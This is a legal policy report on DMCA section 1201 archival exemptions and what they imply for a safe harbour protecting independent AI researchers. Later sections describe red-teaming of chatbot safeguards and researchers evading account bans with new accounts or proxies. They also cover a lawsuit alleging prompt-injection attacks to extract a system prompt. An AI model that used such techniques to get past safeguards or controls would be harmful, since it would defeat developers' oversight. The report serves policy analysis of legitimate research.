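# Archival exemptions from the US ban on bypassing access controls, as a model for independent inspection of AI systems

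## The US ban on bypassing digital locks and how exemptions are made

Section 1201 of title 17 of the United States Code prohibits bypassing the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), when studios and software publishers were beginning to sell works in forms that anyone could copy perfectly. Because the ban also covers bypassing locks for lawful uses, Congress included a procedure, repeated every three years, for exempting particular kinds of work and use. Libraries and archives have obtained exemptions through this procedure since 2003, when the Internet Archive won one for software and games in obsolete formats. What the ban covers and who can grant exemptions partly determine whether a similar exemption could protect researchers who inspect AI systems without the developer's permission.

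### Bypassing a lock and infringing copyright

Studios encrypt the films they sell on DVD. A DVD player can show the film because its manufacturer took out a licence and received the decryption keys. Suppose a film lecturer who has bought the disc wants thirty seconds of it as a file, to show in a class on editing, and runs a program that decrypts the disc and saves the scene. Showing the clip is very probably fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as teaching and criticism. Decrypting the disc is still circumvention, and without an exemption it breaks section 1201(a)(1). (University teachers do have an exemption for short film clips. It exists because of exactly this problem.)

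Under the statute, to "circumvent" a technological measure is to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, a person has to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. On a DVD, the keys are the information, decryption is the process, and the manufacturer's licence supplies the authority. A measure can meet this definition even if it is easy to break. In 2000 a federal court in New York rejected the argument that DVD encryption was too weak to qualify, although a teenager had helped to crack it.

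Infringement is a separate wrong. It means doing something the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work, without permission or a legal excuse. A person can infringe without bypassing a lock, for example by photocopying a novel and selling the copies. The lecturer does bypass a lock, but probably doesn't infringe. DOTmed, a news site for the medical equipment trade, gives the usual reading of the statute, which is that the ban applies even when the bypass is for a noninfringing use, unless an exemption covers it.

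Courts have disagreed about that reading. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable relationship between the bypass and some infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most of the large US AI developers are based, declined to add that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically. The exemption procedure fits the Ninth Circuit's view better, because every temporary exemption has to serve a noninfringing use, and hardly anyone would need one if the ban didn't cover such uses.

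An exemption removes liability only for the act of circumvention. If the lecturer decrypted the disc for an exempt purpose and then posted the whole film online, the studio could still sue for infringement.

### The separate ban on supplying tools

Section 1201(a)(2) forbids people to make, import, sell or otherwise supply technologies, products or services for bypassing access controls. It covers any tool that is designed primarily for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its supplier for circumvention. Section 1201(b) similarly bans tools that defeat copy controls, which stop people who already have access to a work from copying it.

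Temporary exemptions leave both supply bans in place. *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office notice that opened the current round, states in a footnote that the statute gives no authority to make exceptions to the anti-trafficking provisions. The lecturer may therefore decrypt the disc, but a company that sells the lecturer a program for doing so may be breaking the law. This puts exempt users who can write software in a much better position than those who cannot. Hiring a specialist is also legally risky, because the bans cover services too. A research group that found a way past an access control on an AI system would face the same difficulty if it wanted to give its code to another group, even if both groups were free to do the bypassing themselves.

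Congress also wrote several permanent exemptions into the statute, including one for encryption research and one for nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions. The library exemption lets an institution bypass the lock on a commercially available work only to decide whether to acquire a copy, so it doesn't help an archive that already has a copy that won't run. For preservation, archives had to use the exemption procedure held every three years.

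### How a temporary exemption comes about

The Register of Copyrights, who runs the U.S. Copyright Office, collects the evidence and recommends which exemptions to grant. The office is part of the Library of Congress, and the Librarian of Congress adopts the final rule.

The Library of Congress, a government institution, grants exemptions through the Librarian. The Internet Archive, a private nonprofit in San Francisco best known for its stored copies of old web pages, requested and received an exemption but cannot grant one. Anyone who meets an exemption's conditions can rely on it, not only the party that requested it. The final rule from the last round, in the Federal Register (2024), lifts the ban for "persons who engage in certain noninfringing uses" of the works it describes.

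A round starts with petitions. To request a new exemption or a wider version of an existing one, a petitioner files a short form describing the works and the media or devices that hold them. The legal argument and evidence come later.

Renewing an exemption is much easier than obtaining a new one. Under a streamlined process that the U.S. Copyright Office introduced in the round that ended in 2018, the petitioner explains the continuing need, usually in a paragraph or two, and signs a declaration from personal knowledge that nothing material has changed in the facts or the law. To block a streamlined renewal, an opponent has to produce what the Office calls "meaningful opposition", which means evidence, not speculation, that new developments such as a court ruling or a new business model have made the old record unreliable. Renewal still requires a petition. In the 2024 round, the Register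 received petitions to renew every existing exemption except one, which let players with physical disabilities use alternative controllers with video games.

After receiving the petitions, the Office publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, which identifies the exemptions the Register intends to renew and sorts the new proposals into classes. Three rounds of written comment follow. Supporters of a proposal must submit their whole case, including evidence, in the first round. Opponents respond in the second. Supporters reply in the third, when nobody may raise new issues or evidence. Neutral parties with relevant information can comment in the first and third rounds.

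The Office then holds public hearings by video on points the written record leaves unclear, and it may send participants written questions, including about how to word the regulation. The Register consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, and then sends the Librarian a written recommendation with draft regulatory text. The Librarian considers the recommendation and issues the rule.

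For a sense of scale, the Office received 38 renewal petitions and 11 petitions for new or expanded exemptions in the 2024 round, according to the Federal Register. It grouped the new proposals into seven classes, took in about 50 comments, and heard 41 people from 19 groups over three days in April 2024. The whole process, from notice of inquiry to final rule, ran from June 2023 to October 2024. (One of the proposals that failed was an exemption for AI trustworthiness research, meaning tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs.)

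### What petitioners have to prove

People who want an exemption must show that the ban is harming their ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to do so in the next three years. They must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means, according to the Federal Register, that the harm has to be more likely than not.

A petition must meet every part of this test. It must concern an identifiable class of copyrighted works, and the proposed use must be one that copyright law allows. The ban must also be what prevents that use, so a petition fails if the real obstacle is the cost of equipment or an owner's refusal to hand over a copy.

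The Register and the Librarian also weigh five statutory factors:

1. whether copyrighted works are available for use;
2. whether works are available for nonprofit archival, preservation and educational purposes;
3. how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research;
4. what circumvention would do to the market for copyrighted works, or to their value;
5. anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

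The second factor gives preservation a place in this procedure but does not create a right to preserve. An archive that needs to bypass a lock must still show that its intended use of the work is noninfringing. The third factor explicitly includes research, so a researcher with no archival purpose can cite it. The fourth factor weighs against an exemption when the work is still on sale.

The market factor also affects how broadly the Office draws an exemption. The statute provides for exemptions for "a particular class of works", which could in theory be as wide as all computer programs. Since at least 2006, the Register has accepted that it can be appropriate to narrow a class by use or user, to help the people the ban harms without exposing the market to circumvention by everyone else. An exemption for software can therefore apply only to libraries and archives. An exemption for AI inspection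 could in principle be limited to qualified researchers in the same way.

### The current round

The tenth triennial rulemaking is under way. The dates below come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | The Office opens the round and invites petitions |
| 24 August 2026 | Petitions due, for renewals and for new exemptions |
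| 28 September 2026 | Comments on renewal petitions due |
| 28 October 2026 | The Office issues its proposed rule |
| 7 December 2026 | First comments due, from supporters and neutral parties |
| 22 February 2027 | Opposition comments due |
| 22 March 2027 | Reply comments due |
| October 2027 to October 2030 | Term of the exemptions |

The Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption drew meaningful opposition and now has to go through the full process like a new proposal. The Office has ten classes to consider, including this exemption.

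For new proposals, the petition deadline matters more than the comment deadlines, because a proposal that nobody filed by 24 August 2026 has to wait for the eleventh round. On the usual timetable, an exemption from that round would not take effect until October 2030.

### H.R. 6028

Congress may change who makes the final decision. H.R. 6028, a House bill whose text appears in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2026), would replace the Librarian with the Register in section 1201(a)(1), so the official who now recommends exemptions would adopt them. The burden of proof and the factors would stay the same, except that the Register would decide which other factors are appropriate to consider. The President would appoint the Register to a ten-year term with the Senate's consent, and the Register would no longer work under the Librarian's supervision.

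Its sponsor, the Virginia Republican Morgan Griffith, argued in the House that the President should choose the head of the Copyright Office because the office performs executive-type functions. The digital rights group EFF objected that the change would make an already influential office much more political. The bill's supporters described its effect differently. Griffith spoke of the office as part of the executive branch, while the New York Democrat Joseph Morelle said that the amended bill keeps it in the legislative branch. The bill comes amid a court dispute over who controls the post. The White House dismissed the Register, Shira Perlmutter, in May 2025, and she sued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court denied the administration's request to suspend the injunction that protects her, so she remains in office while the case continues, according to the industry group Copyright Alliance's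 *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026).

The House passed H.R. 6028 by voice vote on 8 June 2026, and the Senate received it the next day. LegiScan's *US HB6028* (2026) lists no later action, and Robertson (2026), in *US House approves standalone copyright office; Senate future unclear*, reported on 26 June that senators had yet to take it up. The House passed a second bill with the same title, H.R. 10204, on 14 September. The Senate received it the next day, and FastDemocracy's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2026) lists nothing since. No senator appears to have introduced a counterpart. H.R. 6028 would apply from the day it became law, so if that happened before October 2027, the Register would probably issue the tenth round's exemptions herself.

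The practical difference for an archive or an AI researcher may be small, because petitioners already have to persuade the Register first. But they would lose a second official who could overrule her.

### How people reach an AI model

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and the code that runs them. What an outsider can learn about the model depends on where the weights are and how much of the computation the outsider can see.

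A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, runs on its provider's servers. The user sends text over the internet, the provider's computers run it through the model's weights, and the user receives an answer. The user never holds a copy of the model, and the provider decides who can have an account, how many queries they can send, what filters to apply and when to withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. People with suitable hardware can then run the model themselves, and the developer has no practical way to recall their copies.

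Most outside research on hosted models relies on queries alone, with the researcher choosing the inputs and recording the outputs. This can reveal a good deal. For example, a researcher can test for bias by submitting a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the model's ratings. But queries are much weaker evidence of why the model gave those ratings, or of what it would do in situations that nobody thought to try.

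A researcher with internal access can read a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input. The researcher can also alter the activations and see how the answer changes, or train the model further and see whether a behaviour that safety training had suppressed comes back.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has internal access to it. The provider of a hosted model controls how much outsiders see. Some providers give partial access by letting customers retrain a model through an online service, or by showing the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words. A provider can also open the internals to chosen researchers under contract.

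A user of a hosted model has no copy to unlock, whereas the lecturer with the DVD had the whole film in encrypted form and lacked only permission to decrypt it. To study the model's internals, a researcher would need the provider to grant access or would have to get into the provider's servers. An exemption from section 1201(a)(1) does not require a provider to hand anything over.

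## What libraries and archives may do under their exemptions

Archives that preserve software usually already have a copy, often on a donated floppy disk or CD-ROM, but they need a lawful way to bypass its access controls. The Register of Copyrights has revised the conditions for doing this several times since the first exemption in 2003. The main dispute now is over who may use a copy once an archive has bypassed its controls.

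### Obsolete formats, 2003 to 2010

Many programs from the 1980s ran only from the disk on which the publisher had shipped them. Publishers often put a deliberate flaw on the disk that ordinary copying did not reproduce, and the program quit at startup if it didn't find the flaw. This stopped customers from copying programs for their friends. Years later it also stopped archives from moving old programs to newer storage, because their copies wouldn't run either.

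The Internet Archive asked for an exemption for software with locks of this kind, arguing that the disks were decaying and the machines that could read them were disappearing. The copyrights would expire too late to help, since copyright in a company's software generally lasts 95 years from publication.

The 2003 exemption covered computer programs and video games in obsolete formats that needed the original disk or hardware to run. A format was obsolete if the machine or system needed to use it was "no longer manufactured" or no longer reasonably available in the commercial marketplace. Congress had already put nearly the same definition into section 108 of the Copyright Act, which lets libraries make some copies for preservation and replacement. A program on a Commodore 64 disk qualified because production of that computer had ended in 1994, but a CD-ROM game for the current version of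 Windows did not, even if few copies survived.

The test was about the machine, so it did not matter whether the publisher still sold the same program in a newer format. Anyone could rely on the 2003 exemption, whether a hobbyist or an archive.

In 2006 the Librarian kept the definition of "obsolete" but limited the exemption to preservation or archival copying by a library or archive. It lapsed in 2010. At the time, supporters had to argue for every exemption from scratch in each round, and nobody appears to have asked for this one. Archives had no software exemption of their own for the next five years.

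### Games, other software and films, 2015 to 2021

By 2015 the typical lock on a game had changed, and many games contacted the publisher's server to confirm that the copy was genuine. When the publisher switched the server off, copies that people had paid for stopped working. The Register found in 2015 that fair use tended to favour preserving such games, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation from the last round. The resulting exemption let players restore their own copies for play at home. It also let libraries, archives and museums restore games for preservation, and unlock consoles when necessary.

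Under a condition the Register took from section 108, an institution could not make its preserved copies available outside its premises. She also declined to cover museums that wanted visitors to play the games, calling exhibition "a markedly different activity" from preserving or studying a game in a research setting. She did not decide whether such exhibition would infringe copyright.

In 2018 the exemption expanded to cover games that had never needed a server and were no longer on sale. It also expanded to cover games that kept some content on a server, but only if the institution lawfully had a copy of the server's code as well as the player's copy. For most online games, the publisher has the only copy of that code, so an archive still needs the publisher's cooperation. One petitioner wanted to let "affiliate archivists" outside the institution take part. The Acting Register refused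 because she thought this would loosen the limit on access outside the premises.

Software other than games got its own exemption in the same round. The petitioners were the Software Preservation Network, which represents institutions that preserve software, and the Library Copyright Alliance, which represents library associations. They pointed out that old files often become unreadable when the program that created them is no longer available. BSA, a trade group for software companies, quoted their claim that "Obsolescence is common in physical storage media in as few as five years" in its filing against the proposal. The games industry's trade association, ESA, called the proposal "incredibly broad" but said it supported serious preservation work that did not endanger game companies' rights. The Acting Register recommended most of what the petitioners wanted, but limited the exemption to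 the premises, as with games.

In 2021, the two groups tried to remove that limit from both exemptions, citing travel costs for researchers and teachers and COVID-19 health rules. The Register agreed to remove it for software other than games, but restricted who could use the programs remotely and how. She thought the market for discontinued programs was limited, and the U.S. Copyright Office notes that opposition was lacking. She refused to remove the limit for games, citing a "heightened risk of market harm", but said she was open to a more specific request with better evidence.

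The 2021 round also produced an exemption for films on DVD and Blu-ray. It lets an institution copy a damaged or deteriorating disc if it can't get a replacement at a fair price and no streaming or download service offers it the film on fair terms.

### The present conditions

The current rules for software and games have most of their conditions in common. The table gives the main differences.

| Condition | Software other than games | Video games |
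|---|---|---|
| Copy | Lawfully acquired | Lawfully acquired as a complete game |
| Availability | No longer reasonably available in the commercial marketplace | The same, or the publisher has ended the server support needed to authenticate the game |
| Purpose | Preserving a program, or digital materials that need the program | Preserving a game in playable form |
| Use outside the premises | One user at a time for each lawfully owned copy, for a limited time, for private study, scholarship or research | None |

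Suppose a university archive receives a novelist's papers, including drafts saved in a word processor from 1988. The archive also has the word processor on its original disk, but a lock prevents the program from running from a copy. The software exemption lets the archive bypass the lock even if it only wants the drafts, because the exemption covers materials that depend on a program.

The archive must have acquired the program lawfully. Otherwise an institution could use the exemption for pirated software. For games, the copy must also be complete, which usually means people can play it without any creative content from an outside server. An archive therefore can't use the exemption to reconstruct the missing parts of an online game by copying material it never had.

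The availability condition protects sales, so if the publisher still sells the word processor, the archive is supposed to buy it. This is stricter in one respect than the 2003 test, because a publisher that reissues an old program for modern computers can bring it back within the ban even though nobody makes the original machine. For a game that needs a server to authenticate it, the end of server support replaces the market test. The publisher must have announced the end of support and ended it, or the server must have been down for at least six months, so that a temporary outage isn't treated as abandonment.

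Preservation must be the sole purpose of the bypass. The exemption does not cover a museum that unlocks a game because it would make a popular exhibit, even if the museum also keeps an archival copy.

The institution has to be an eligible library, archive or museum, and the rule defines eligibility by what the institution does:

- it opens its collections to the public or routinely makes them available to outside researchers;
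- it has a public service mission;
- its trained staff or volunteers provide the professional services normal for such institutions;
- it builds its collections from lawfully acquired or licensed materials;
- it uses reasonable digital security measures.

These tests stop a private collector from qualifying just by calling a collection an archive. They don't require a university affiliation or a particular corporate form. In 2024 Thomas Sullivan, an individual petitioner, proposed opening the game exemption to any institution dedicated to preserving games. The Register refused because nobody had produced evidence that such institutions existed outside the categories the rule already covered. The security test instead guards against unlocked copies leaking from the archive and circulating freely.

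The institution must also not seek any direct or indirect commercial advantage. This keeps an archive from becoming a rival publisher of old software, though what counts as commercial is harder to determine.

The exemptions for ordinary software and for games differ most in their limits on use outside the premises. For ordinary software, an institution may give remote access if it "has no notice" that the user wants the program for something other than private study, scholarship or research. It must refuse someone who admits to wanting a word processor to run a business, but it doesn't have to investigate other users or ask them for a research plan. To use a game, a researcher has to visit the building.

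### The 2024 dispute over remote access to games

The Software Preservation Network and the Library Copyright Alliance returned in 2024 with a narrower proposal for games. An institution would review remote applicants individually and grant access only for scholarship, teaching or research. Access would last for a limited time, with a copyright notice for the user and restrictions suited to the material. As written, the proposal's checks on users were much stricter than those already applied to other software.

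The petitioners wanted to save researchers the time and cost of travel and help them work together. Old games can be very rare, and often only a few institutions hold them. Second-hand copies turn up on sites such as eBay, but the petitioners said they were hard to find, often expensive, and sometimes useless without equally rare hardware.

Their best-known evidence came from the Video Game History Foundation, a nonprofit that preserves games and their history. Its July 2023 survey, by Phil Salvador, found that only 13 percent of classic games (those issued before 2010) published in the United States were still in release. The petitioners told the Register that more than 87 percent of historic games were no longer sold in their original form. Salvador accepted that some reissues sold well and that the industry was making more effort to bring old games back, but he warned that the services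 offering those reissues would eventually close, taking the games out of release again.

Two companies that reissue old games, Antstream and Limited Run Games, supported the proposal. They and the petitioners said that commercial and logistical problems, not scholars' access to archives, held back reissues. The companies' support was useful evidence because such businesses would be among the first to lose money if archives began to compete with reissues.

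ESA answered with examples of what it called "a vibrant and growing market" for authorised classic games, including reissues and subscription services. Joint Creators, a coalition of entertainment trade associations, and the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption also opposed the proposal. The opponents argued that remote users would play the games for fun. Some individual supporters of the proposal had written comments that backed up this argument, including one in favour of "historical preservation and public enjoyment". ESA called the proposed safeguards illusory because the rule let institutions decide who counted as a researcher. It also acknowledged at the hearing that its members would not support remote access under any combination of limits.

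Much of the argument concerned emulation, which means making one computer behave like another so that old software will run. An archive can run the emulator on its own server and show the game in the researcher's web browser. The petitioners said this would let the archive control access and display source code or design documents beside the running game. But they had left emulation out of the proposed rule to keep their methods flexible. They said emulation could reproduce the original experience well enough for research, and also that it lacked features that made games attractive for recreation. Witnesses disagreed about whether a copy of the game would reach the user's computer.

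The Register, Shira Perlmutter, refused. Her reasons followed the four factors that US courts use to decide whether a use is fair:

- **Purpose.** Preservation, research and teaching generally favour fair use. But remote access also involves distributing, displaying or performing a game, and she thought the petitioners had defended preservation in general without making the case for these particular uses. Wider access would also make recreational play more likely.
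- **Nature of the work.** Games are often highly expressive, which weighs against fair use. Other computer programs are more functional.
- **Amount copied.** Copying a whole game may be necessary for research, so this did not necessarily count against the petitioners. It would not favour them if people used the copies as substitutes for buying the game.
- **Effect on the market.** The opponents had shown a substantial market for older games, and the safeguards were too vague for her to conclude that they would prevent harm to it.

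She was also wary of emulators that add features to a game, because the additions might infringe the copyright owner's right to make adaptations. She thought they also departed from the traditional idea of preserving an object as it was.

The 13 percent figure and ESA's evidence of a strong market can both be true, because the survey counted titles while ESA pointed to sales, and a small share of famous titles can account for most of the money. The exemption would have applied only to games no longer reasonably available, so the games already on sale were mostly irrelevant. The important questions were how often a game that an archive had made available would later have had a profitable reissue, and how many sales that reissue would have lost to the archive. Neither side seems to have measured this. The petitioners had the burden of proof, so the lack of evidence counted against them.

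The order of the legal test also limited the survey's effect. The Register decided that the petitioners had not shown the use was likely to be fair, so the Register did not consider how much the ban harmed research. The scarcity of old games would have been most relevant to that question.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, supported the proposal and thought the revised wording answered Perlmutter's 2021 objections. Perlmutter replied that its comments focused on policy, whereas the statute required her to find that the use was likely to be noninfringing. She wrote in her recommendation that a refusal is not a judgment on the merits of the activity. The games industry nevertheless welcomed the refusal as confirmation that "the current level of video game preservation is appropriate", in a statement reprinted in infoDOCKET's *U.S.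 Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024).

The disagreement resumed in July 2026, after Sony announced the end of physical discs for PlayStation. *As PlayStation kills physical discs* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the Video Game History Foundation was again asking ESA for a legal path to preservation. The game exemption covers downloaded games, but once a publisher withdraws a game sold only online, lawful copies may be much harder for archives to find, because players generally can't resell downloads as they can discs.

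### One remote user for each copy

In 2024, the same petitioners asked for permission to let several people use other preserved software remotely at the same time. The rule then allowed "one user at a time", which they said archives could read in two ways. An archive with three copies of a program could perhaps serve three people, or it might have to serve one person however many copies it owned.

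The Register clarified that the first reading was correct. An archive may serve one remote user at a time for each copy it lawfully owns and has unlocked. If it owns three copies of a design program from the 1990s, three students can use the program from home while a fourth waits. The archive can't make 27 more copies so that a class of 30 can use the program together.

The petitioners wanted to remove the limit. They relied on *Apple v. Corellium* (2023), in which a federal appeals court held that Corellium's copying of Apple's iPhone software to build virtual phones for security researchers was fair use. The Register distinguished the case because Corellium had added features for research, while archives would give users essentially the whole original program. She also noted that the decision was not binding precedent and came ten days before an important Supreme Court ruling on fair use.

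She agreed with the opponents that extra copies would be "perfect substitutes" for the original. Her reasoning here is fairly thin, because she did not identify any sales that the extra copies would replace. The exemption covers only software that is no longer reasonably available, and in 2021 she had described the market for it as limited. Still, the limit is easy to apply, because an archive only has to count the copies it owns.

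The petitioners also tried to replace "private study" with "teaching" in the rule. They proposed this in a footnote to their reply comments, after opponents' last chance to respond in writing, and the Register rejected it as too late. For the same reason, she rejected a request to allow remote access to games whose servers had shut down.

### Looking at a work before acquiring it

Section 1201(d) permanently exempts nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions, but only for deciding whether to acquire a work. FindLaw mentions the exemption's central requirement, a "good faith" determination. Of the provisions written for libraries, this one comes closest to a right to inspect, because its purpose is to let an outsider examine a work and judge it.

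Suppose a college library is considering buying a database that comes on an encrypted disc. If it has no other reasonable way to examine an identical copy, it may unlock the disc to check whether the contents are worth the price. Under the statute, the library may not keep that copy longer than the decision requires or use it for any other purpose, and the acquisition must be for a use that copyright law permits.

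To qualify for the exemption, a library or archive must also open its collections to the public, or at least to unaffiliated people doing research in a specialised field. An institution that abuses the exemption for commercial advantage or financial gain faces civil remedies for the first offence and loses the exemption for repeated offences.

Section 1201(d) has limited practical value for most libraries. The ban on supplying circumvention tools still applies, so a library can't rely on the section to get a tool from someone else, and a vendor that wants the sale will often offer a trial anyway. The exemption also ends once the library decides whether to buy, and it doesn't allow the copy to be used for any other purpose, such as testing an AI program for bias and publishing the results as research. Like a temporary exemption, section 1201(d) gives no right to demand a copy.

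### Preservation in the 2026 round

The three archival exemptions, which cover games, other software and films, seem likely to be renewed for another term. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists renewal petitions for all three, and the October 2026 proposal would continue them with their present wording.

A wider exemption would have to come through one of the round's ten proposed classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, lists two video game classes among them but does not describe what they would allow, so it is unclear whether either would address remote access. If neither does, researchers will probably have to keep visiting archives to use preserved games until at least October 2030.

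## What a safe harbour for AI researchers would protect them from

An archival exemption protects an institution only from the claim that it broke section 1201. A researcher who tests an AI system against the developer's wishes could also face claims for breach of contract, computer misuse or theft of trade secrets, and the developer can close the researcher's account without going to court. Researchers have therefore asked for a safe harbour, a promise or rule that would protect anyone who meets certain conditions from all these risks.

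### Exemptions, safe harbours and duties of access

Suppose a graduate student with an ordinary paid account wants to know how easily someone could talk a hosted chatbot into helping a stalker find a person's home address. The developer's terms forbid requests like this and attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

If a test involved bypassing access controls, an exemption would lift the ban on doing so, whether or not the developer agreed. The developer could still sue the researcher for breaching its terms or close the researcher's account.

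Under a safe harbour, the developer would promise not to do either as long as the student followed certain rules, such as reporting a serious flaw before publishing it. The terms would still bind everyone else. Most current proposals ask companies to make this promise voluntarily, but a legislature could also impose it whether or not developers consent.

Neither an exemption nor a safe harbour would give the student any access that other customers lack. That would require a legal duty to provide access, which some European laws impose. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill from the office of California Republican Jay Obernolte, would create such a duty in the United States. Large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's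 *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. This would not help the student, because developers would have to give access only to the licensed auditors.

### Suspended accounts and breach of terms

Losing an account is the most common of these risks, as far as the record shows. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often.

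The paper details the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors, who worked with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to show that Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended users got no refund, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

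Suspension is a real risk, but its frequency is unknown. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody outside the group can tell how many there were or what the users had done. Their account of the wider effects comes from informal discussions with colleagues. They wrote that some researchers chose milder tests than they would have liked, such as testing text instead of images. They also noted that this evidence is biased because it leaves out people who were too worried to do the research at all.

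If a laboratory uses one account for all its work on a model, a ban prompted by a study of stalking could also interrupt its other studies. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers run them locally, but they still come with licence terms. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

Lawsuits over terms of service are much rarer. No AI developer appears to have sued an academic or a journalist for testing a model. A contract claim would usually be worth little, since a few hundred prompts cause little financial damage. But companies have made threatening statements. In its December 2023 terms, Midjourney warned users that if their infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss claims in the *New York Times*'s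 copyright suit and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to produce its evidence. Although OpenAI was defending itself, the allegation showed that a developer might describe unwelcome testing as a computer crime.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It covers accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can enforce it, and private companies that suffer certain losses can sue under it. For years some courts read it to cover people who used a computer for a forbidden purpose, which could have made breaching a website's terms a federal crime.

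The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA. According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the decision means that the Act doesn't apply to people who have authorised access to data but use it for an impermissible purpose. It still applies to someone who enters a part of the system that is closed to them, such as another user's files.

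The student with the chatbot is in a similar position to Van Buren. The developer lets the student send prompts, and the student sends some that the terms forbid. This gives the student a strong defence, but the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can close off part of a computer or whether a contract can too.

The defence is weaker after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit said that breaking a website's terms was not enough for liability under the Act, but it held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Ilona Cohen describes researchers who open new accounts or use proxy servers after a developer has blocked them. Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report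 software flaws. If the student got around a block in this way, the developer could argue that it had already withdrawn its permission.

A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Many claims over ordinary prompting would fail this test. But the cost of responding to an incident counts as a loss, so a developer that assigned several engineers to investigate could reach the threshold.

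Criminal charges are less likely still. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy also rules out charges based only on breaching an access restriction in terms of service. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if that section objects. The policy does not protect people who claim to be doing research but look for flaws in order to extort money.

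It is less clear whether the definition covers the student. A chatbot that helps a stalker is unsafe, but its behaviour may not be a "security flaw or vulnerability". The same is true of a model that rates women's job applications below men's. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Cohen said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it as of January 2026.

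The policy also binds only federal prosecutors. It has no effect on civil suits under the CFAA, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, and it doesn't affect state hacking laws either. The department can change it without asking Congress. But there is little sign that federal prosecutors want to pursue AI researchers. Their computer crime section supported the 2024 petition for a section 1201 exemption, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy memo to Congress by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024).

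### Trade secrets and section 1201

The most relevant lawsuits so far come from a dispute between competitors. OpenEvidence sells an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical over OpenEvidence's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide a model's behaviour. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway used stolen credentials to get into the service and then carried out dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs written to make a model disregard its instructions. It claimed violations of the CFAA and the DMCA, breach of contract, and theft of trade secrets.

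Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to an article on JD Supra, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not shown that Pathway accessed anything nonpublic, and that prompting a system through its public interface was lawful reverse engineering. The second argument could matter a great deal to researchers, because federal trade secret law treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret.

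The court never answered that question in the Pathway suit, which Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) described as perhaps the most closely watched trade secret case in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence dropped the suit after Doximity, a company it was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence would pursue its allegations in the Doximity case instead, but that case has since settled, as Hughes (2026) reported in October in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. A third suit, over alleged breaches of OpenEvidence's terms of service, also settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

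A trade secret claim doesn't require the two sides to be competitors, and publishing a system prompt could destroy its secrecy whatever the publisher's motive. A company does have less reason to sue a researcher than a competitor, since the researcher isn't taking its customers.

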